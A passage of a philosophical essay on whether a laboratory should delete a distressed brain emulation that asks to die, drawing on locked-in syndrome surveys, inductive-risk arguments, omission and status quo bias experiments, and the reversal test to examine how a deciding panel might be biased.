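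Doctors make similar forecasts. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss* cites studies in which people, including physicians, rated a lasting vegetative state as worse than death, and a minimally conscious state as worse still. It warns against taking these ratings literally, because someone who calls a condition worse than death may be expressing horror at it without meaning that doctors should let everyone in that condition die.

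People's ratings of a condition also depend on the circumstances they imagine. *Does context matter?* describes an experiment in Australia, Ireland and the UK in which people valued a range of health states. British participants' answers implied that 12% of the states were worse than being dead when no background was given, and 25% when they imagined having three months to live and limited support. The share rose from 16% to 33% in Australia and from 5% to 15% in Ireland. If support makes this much difference, a laboratory that isolates a suffering emulation, or lets it believe that nobody is working on a repair, may be creating part of the *S* it is trying to estimate.

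People with locked-in syndrome can report on a condition that most others dread. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed members of a French association for people with the syndrome. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* summarises the answers of 65 of them. Seventy-two per cent said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their relationships. Only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 7% wished for euthanasia.

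The same summary describes a follow-up of 39 patients between 2007 and 2013, in which nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life. How disabled they were at the start did not predict how they felt six years later. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) likewise reports, from existing literature, that patients rate their lives more highly than carers and relatives assume.

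The gap may arise because healthy people picture the moment of losing their abilities and forget the years of ordinary life that would follow, with friends, meals and television. They may also underestimate how much their desires would change. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* uses the locked-in reports to dispute the assumption that patients with hidden awareness must be suffering terribly. That is a fair warning against guessing, but patients with hidden awareness often have much more brain damage than locked-in patients and no way to communicate, so their lives could be a good deal worse.

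The reports of happiness need to be read as cautiously as the gloomy forecasts. Bruno's team sent the survey to 168 people. Ninety-one replied, and the team excluded 26 of them because they had skipped the questions about quality of life. The 72% who were happy are therefore 47 of the remaining 65 people. The share of all 168 who were happy is presumably somewhere between 28%, if everyone left out was unhappy, and 89%, if they were all happy. But the survey could easily have missed people who were too depressed to answer. People who can move only their eyes also need a helper to record their answers, and may not want to tell a tired husband or wife how bad things are.

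The survey could not reach anyone who had already died, and some of those people may have died because they found the condition unbearable. If 60 out of 100 people adapt to a condition and 40 do not, and half of those 40 refuse further treatment and die, a survey of the remaining 80 will find that 75% are happy. A newly paralysed patient who reads that figure will think the chance of adapting is higher than 60%. Survivors' answers are authoritative about their own lives, but they do not show that the people who chose to die would have adapted.

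People can also be happy without wanting to be kept alive. In the locked-in survey, 58% did not want resuscitation if their hearts stopped. If that percentage and the 72% who were happy are both out of the same 65 people, at least 30% of the 65 were happy and did not want resuscitation. A laboratory that cheered up an emulation would still have to ask whether it wanted to go on.

Bruno's team found that people who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. They recommended telling recently paralysed patients who want to die that they have a good chance of regaining a happy and meaningful life. They also recommended postponing decisions about euthanasia until the patient's condition is stable, but did not recommend refusing such requests permanently.

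### How much evidence of awareness to demand

A test for awareness can miss a patient who is aware or report awareness in one who is not. Researchers can make either mistake rarer by moving the cut-off for a positive result, but the other then becomes more common. In *Risk, diagnostic error, and the clinical science of consciousness*, Andrew Peterson and colleagues (2015) argued that how morally bad each mistake is may therefore affect which statistical method researchers should use. The bioethicist L. Syd M Johnson has argued similarly about the inferences doctors draw from brain injuries.

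Both apply an older argument in the philosophy of science, which *The risk of biological race* traces to Richard Rudner, with a modern version by Heather Douglas. Scientists can never be certain of a conclusion, so they must decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer reasonably depends on what would happen if they were wrong. A chemist should want better evidence before declaring a drug safe to swallow than before declaring it worth another experiment.

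Suppose 25 of 100 unresponsive patients are aware. A test with a strict cut-off identifies 10 of the 25 and wrongly flags 1 of the other 75 as aware. With a lenient cut-off, it identifies 20 and wrongly flags 15. The lenient cut-off finds 10 more aware patients but raises 14 more false alarms, so it is better if missing an aware patient is more than 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

How bad each mistake is depends on what people will do with the result, so one diagnosis cannot serve every purpose equally well. When nurses decide whether to give pain relief during a procedure, missing an aware patient could leave that patient in agony, while a false alarm usually means some unnecessary medication, so the lenient cut-off is clearly better. When doctors are about to tell a family that their daughter can hear them, a stricter cut-off makes more sense, because a false alarm may keep the family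 at her bedside for years.

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner's argument, saying that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let whoever makes the decision weigh the consequences of a mistake. Rudner had already replied that deciding on a probability also means deciding that the evidence for it is good enough. He has a point, since someone has to choose a method before there is a probability to report, as Bodien and colleagues did when they set limits to guard against false alarms. But Jeffrey's advice suits a decision whose threshold already accounts for *D*, since a laboratory that also shaded its estimate of *q* would count *D* twice. The engineers should report their honest estimate and explain which mistakes their methods favour.

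*Everything and nothing is conscious* observes that researchers have traditionally assumed that non-human beings lack consciousness until evidence shows otherwise, partly because they would rather miss a real effect than report a false one. Researchers who applied this assumption to an emulation would dismiss its complaints until someone proved that it could suffer. This would do the most harm by leading a laboratory to skip cheap measures to relieve the distress.

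### What carries over to an emulation

The self-fulfilling prophecy can also occur with emulations. If laboratories delete every emulation with a certain fault, engineers will never see one recover from it, and the next laboratory will assume the fault is hopeless. Lagebrant and her colleagues could test the doctors' beliefs only because doctors in South Korea and Italy behaved differently. If every laboratory followed the same rule, whether to delete on request or always to refuse, nobody could measure how often the rule was wrong. A shared register of requests, decisions and later outcomes would help, provided that it records both what each surviving emulation can do and how it feels about having been kept running.

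Tests on copies could supply some of the missing evidence, but repairing one fault is weak evidence that another can be repaired. Specialists who had each treated many cardiac patients still disagreed about half of Elmer's cases. The first panel of engineers to estimate *q* would probably do worse, because it would have no past recoveries to go on.

The recovery rates themselves do not apply to emulations. An injured brain improves partly because swelling goes down, sedatives wear off and surviving nerve cells form new connections, so doctors can give a family good reasons to wait two weeks. An emulation has no swelling, and it will reorganise itself only if its modellers reproduced the processes that let a brain do so. A laboratory would therefore mislead an emulation by telling it to be patient because brain injuries heal.

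The locked-in surveys apply only partly to emulations. They are good evidence that people misjudge lives unlike their own, so engineers who have never been emulations are likely to judge an emulation's life to be better or worse than it is. They also give some reason to hope that an emulation distressed at losing its body might get used to it. But people with locked-in syndrome adapt using brain systems for mood and motivation that mostly still work. If the scan damaged those systems, or the modellers left them out, the emulation may never be able to adapt, and the happiness of 47 people in France would be no evidence that it will.

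## Experiments on whether the default is a bias

Engineers who refuse to delete a suffering emulation may have weighed the two errors and found wrongful deletion worse. They may also simply dislike deleting it themselves. Psychologists have studied two biases that could produce such a refusal without any weighing. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm someone causes by acting as worse than equal harm they allow by doing nothing. Status quo bias is an unreasonable preference for an option because it leaves things as they are. Both biases favour leaving a running emulation on, because deleting it is an act and a change.

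### Vaccines, salad dressing and inherited money

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent every case, but its side effects would kill some children, not necessarily the same ones. The students had to name the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should still make it compulsory. Any rate up to 9 in 10,000 would save lives overall, but only 9% of the students would accept a rate that high. Another 57% set a limit between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no deaths from the vaccine at all. (Ritov and Baron write that most of their subjects showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

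Some students may have objected to compulsion, so a second experiment also asked about vaccinating a child of their own. The average limit was about 5.5 deaths in 10,000, about the same as for a law. A parent who kept to that limit would refuse a vaccine that kills 7 in 10,000 and leave the child exposed to a disease that kills 10. When Ritov and Baron asked people in a pilot study to explain such answers, many mentioned responsibility. One wrote that if the child died from the vaccine, "It would have been my fault".

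*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) described a tennis player who knows that the house salad dressing will make his opponent ill. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another his opponent orders it unprompted and he keeps quiet. About 65% of 57 subjects rated keeping quiet as less immoral. To check that subjects weren't just assuming a milder intention when the player kept quiet, the researchers wrote a version in which he is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent orders it. Of the 33 people who said the intention was the same in both endings, 10 still thought it worse to recommend the dressing, and none thought it worse to keep quiet.

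The same researchers asked 48 people about an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage and a treatment that prevents this but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. In 13% of the answers, people rated doing nothing above the safer treatment. When the researchers swapped the percentages, only 2% of the answers favoured the treatment, which was now the riskier option. Whether people imagined themselves as the doctor, the patient or a health official made no reliable difference to the results.

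*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis, combined 49 results from 21 samples. The average difference between acts and omissions was 0.45 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.77, so the effect could be slight or fairly large. The meta-analysis also found some signs that journals had published positive results more readily. The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. A panel deciding about an emulation might therefore be less biased than the public that judges the panel afterwards, although fear of that judgement could affect the decision.

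In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser tested status quo bias by asking people to imagine inheriting money and choosing among shares in a moderately risky company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Others were told that much of the money was already in one of these. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reports that an investment became much more popular when the money was already in it, even though moving it would cost almost nothing. It also describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and some with cheaper, unreliable service. About 60% of each group preferred their own service, and about 6% preferred the other group's. The customers may have preferred their own service because they had arranged their lives around it, but a similar explanation is less likely for the imaginary inheritance.

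Ritov and Baron point out that most such experiments mix reluctance to act with attachment to the present state, because keeping the status quo usually means doing nothing. When they separated the two in another study, only the reluctance to act affected people's choices. If this holds for decisions about emulations, a panel that refuses to erase one might still allow the erasure if the computer were set to do it at midnight unless someone pressed a button.

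### When treating acts differently is a mistake

The experiments show that many people treat acts and omissions differently, but not that they are wrong to do so. Spranca and colleagues acknowledge that they call this a "bias" on the assumption that there is no moral difference when intentions, knowledge and consequences are the same. Someone who believes in a constraint against killing can accept all their data and still think the subjects answered correctly. The researchers reply that philosophers who defend the distinction rely on intuitions, which may be products of the same bias. That is possible, but an intuition isn't false just because many people share it. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, also question whether parents' reluctance to vaccinate shows omission bias.

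Ritov and Baron give an argument for their assumption. Suppose you must either kill five people or let ten die, and chance decides which members of a population will be the victims. Each member is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so each would want you to act. The argument seems to suit an emulation very well, because the same individual faces both errors and has already said which it prefers. But that preference supports the argument only if the emulation's mind is sound.

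One of their findings looks more like a plain mistake. They told students that 100 in every 10,000 children were susceptible to death from the vaccine and that no test could identify them. The overall risk stayed the same, yet 12 of the 24 students whose answers they analysed became less willing to vaccinate their own child or support a law, and only 2 became more willing. Telling students about a similar group susceptible to the disease had no consistent effect. Not knowing which children were susceptible made students wary of vaccinating but not of leaving children unvaccinated, even though nobody could find out in either case.

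Engineers could easily do the same, for example by saying that they cannot delete an emulation until they know what is causing its distress. If they can find out, this is a good reason to wait. If they can't, *q* already accounts for their ignorance, and they know just as little about what they will inflict by keeping the emulation running.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord looked for a way to detect status quo bias without first settling what is right. Their example is a safe treatment that would make everyone more intelligent. If someone thinks the consequences would be bad overall, Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. Most people would say no. Someone who rejects both changes believes that the present level is better than those just above and below it. Very few levels can meet that condition, so they need to explain why the present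 one should. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

Sometimes there is a good reason to keep the default. The metric system may be better than American units, but the drawbacks of switching could outweigh the benefits for the United States. A change may also carry a large risk for a small benefit.

The test works well on a laboratory's threshold for deletion. Suppose the laboratory requires 95% confidence before deleting an emulation and objects to lowering the threshold to 90%. It should then consider raising it to 99%. If it objects to that too, it needs a reason for 95%, such as an argument that wrongful deletion is 19 times as bad as wrongful continuation. The fact that other laboratories use 95% is not a sufficient reason.

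Bostrom and Ord's test is harder to apply to deletion itself, because they designed it for quantities that vary continuously, whereas an emulation either runs or doesn't. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlooked a reply available to defenders of the status quo.

Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, is easier to adapt. In it, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain, so doctors offset the damage with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the poison clears, and people are about to become more intelligent than they ever were. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if this rise in intelligence is welcome, it would also have been good to give the treatment if there had never been any poison.

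For an emulation, a power cut can replace the poison:

1. The emulation is running in distress and asks for deletion, and a panel refuses.
2. A power cut stops the same emulation. Its file survives, and its last message asks the laboratory not to resume it.
3. Resuming it would bring about the future that deletion would have prevented, with the same chance of recovery and the same risk of agony.
4. If the panel also refuses to resume it, the value of that future cannot explain both refusals.

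Suppose a good future is worth 100 points and a bad one −200. If they are equally likely, running the emulation is worth −50 on average, so the panel should delete it in the first case and leave it off in the second. If the good future has an 80% chance, running it is worth 40 on average, so the panel should keep it running in the first case and resume it in the second. Unless the average is exactly zero, a panel that refuses to delete it in the first case and refuses to resume it in the second makes the worse choice in one of them.

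It may still feel natural to refuse both times, because the good years ahead of a running emulation look like something it would lose, while the same years look like a missed gain once it has stopped. Bostrom and Ord recount an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 of them, 72% of subjects chose it over a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 would die, only 22% chose it. Expertise may not protect a panel from this effect, since doctors comparing lung cancer treatments also gave different answers when they read about deaths instead of survivors.

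The test does not show which of the two refusals should be revised. In the story of the poisoned water, nearly everyone is sure that adding poison would be absurd, so that judgement can correct the other one. People are probably less sure that the laboratory should leave the emulation off. Their reluctance to resume it could itself be omission bias, and the right correction might be to turn the emulation back on.

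### Explaining the two refusals

A panel that refuses both times can appeal to the constraint against killing. Erasing the emulation would be killing it, and resuming it might inflict agony on someone the power cut had spared. This position is consistent, and Bostrom and Ord allow for it because their test concerns only consequences. The midnight button tests whether the constraint is the panel's real reason. A panel that objects only to killing should find it easier to let the time run out than to order deletion. If it would press the button every night, it probably believes that the laboratory has a duty to keep the emulation alive, and that duty would also seem to require resuming a stopped one.

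The panel may also be wrong about which option is the omission. In another experiment by Spranca and colleagues, about half the subjects judged people less harshly when the harm would have happened even if those people had not been there. The laboratory cannot use this excuse for the emulation's distress, because the program would not be running without it.

Another explanation is that keeping a stored file preserves options that erasing it would remove. That is a good reason not to erase anything, but the laboratory could also preserve options by pausing the running emulation and storing its file. A panel that cares about preserving options should therefore be willing to pause. It should also reconsider its decision about the stopped emulation if the file were decaying and engineers could save it only by running it. Storage may only postpone a deletion, however, and Bradley and Saad ask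 what would stop a developer from eventually destroying its backups wrongfully.

Respect for the emulation's wishes explains why the panel would leave it off, but makes the first refusal harder to defend, because the same damaged mind made both requests and any doubt about one applies to the other. The panel could reply that honoring the last message only requires people to refrain from acting, while honoring the plea for deletion requires them to act. As in the court cases on refusing treatment, that distinction supports keeping the file but not keeping the program running. If the emulation had instead used its last message to ask the laboratory to resume it as soon as possible, and the panel would still leave it off, then the panel was not acting out of respect for the request.

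All these explanations can justify keeping the file. But unless stopping an emulation counts as killing it even when its file is kept, none of them explains why a laboratory that would have left a distressed emulation off after a power cut should otherwise keep it running against its will.

### Interests on both sides

People who want to delete the emulation also have reasons to distrust themselves. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people in a position of responsibility showed the opposite of omission bias and were too ready to act. Engineers who look after an emulation are in such a position. Hearing it beg for death every morning would distress them, and deletion would end that distress whether or not it was right for the emulation. Deletion would also save money and remove an embarrassing emulation that might complain to a regulator.

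On the other side, a damaged emulation that can describe its own symptoms may be the laboratory's most valuable research subject. The laboratory might have spent years making it and have no second brain to scan.

Bradley and Saad say that Emma's makers have an incentive to prevent only the appearance of suffering. This incentive can favour either wrongful deletion or wrongful continuation, because a laboratory can remove the appearance by deleting a distressed emulation, editing what it says, or keeping it away from outsiders. A laboratory with this incentive would probably delete an emulation it had no use for, but keep running and silence one that it needed.

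The story of Emma, an emulation, includes several ways to silence a request for deletion. The company often returns her to an earlier, more productive state, because running her is costly once her performance has declined. It can also train her to say how happy she is to be filing taxes. It has less reason to remove her capacity for pain, because that would probably make her less capable. If a laboratory adjusts an emulation and the emulation then withdraws its request, outsiders should therefore ask what the engineers changed before they treat the withdrawal as good news.

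A panel can look for each of these influences by imagining the case without it.

| Possible influence | Error it makes more likely | What to imagine |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at hearing the pleas | Wrongful deletion | The emulation suffers as much but cannot speak |
| The cost of running the emulation | Wrongful deletion | An outside fund pays |
| Embarrassment at a failed scan | Wrongful deletion | A rival laboratory made the emulation |
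| Its value as a research subject | Wrongful continuation | The research is finished |
| Fear of blame for acting | Wrongful continuation | The computer will erase the emulation unless someone acts |

If the panel's answer changes in any of these imagined cases, something other than the emulation's interests was affecting it. Money can be a legitimate reason if other patients need it, but then the panel should say so. Nobody knows how strong these influences are, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Handing the decision to outsiders would keep the money, the embarrassment and the research from influencing it, but outsiders would still hear the pleas and could fear blame.

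### Whether the default follows the facts

A justified default should also change when the facts that justify it change, namely the emulation's prospects, how much it suffers and whether a later review could reveal anything. The table starts from the earlier example of a single decisive review, in which a good future is worth 100 points, a lifetime of suffering −200 and the distress of waiting −5. Each later row changes one thing.

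| Case | Confidence needed to delete now |
|---|---|
| The original example | 95% |
| The good future is worth only 20 points | 75% |
| The distress of waiting costs 50 points | 50% |
| There will be no review | 33% |

A panel that is 80% sure that deletion is right should wait in the first case and delete in the other three. If it refuses in all four, the prospects, suffering and review it gives as reasons may not affect its answer. If it deletes in all four, it ignores a review worth waiting for. The check is useful only when the panel's confidence lies between the lowest and highest thresholds, because a panel that is 20% sure should refuse every time and one that is 97% sure should delete every time.

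A panel that relies on the constraint against killing may also give the same answer in all four cases without being biased. But its answer should depend on whether the emulation has validly consented and on whether stopping it counts as killing. The panel could test itself as Ritov and Baron tested their students, by having each member answer several versions of the case in writing. This would work best before the members learn which version is real, because afterwards they could adjust their other answers to fit the one they want to give.
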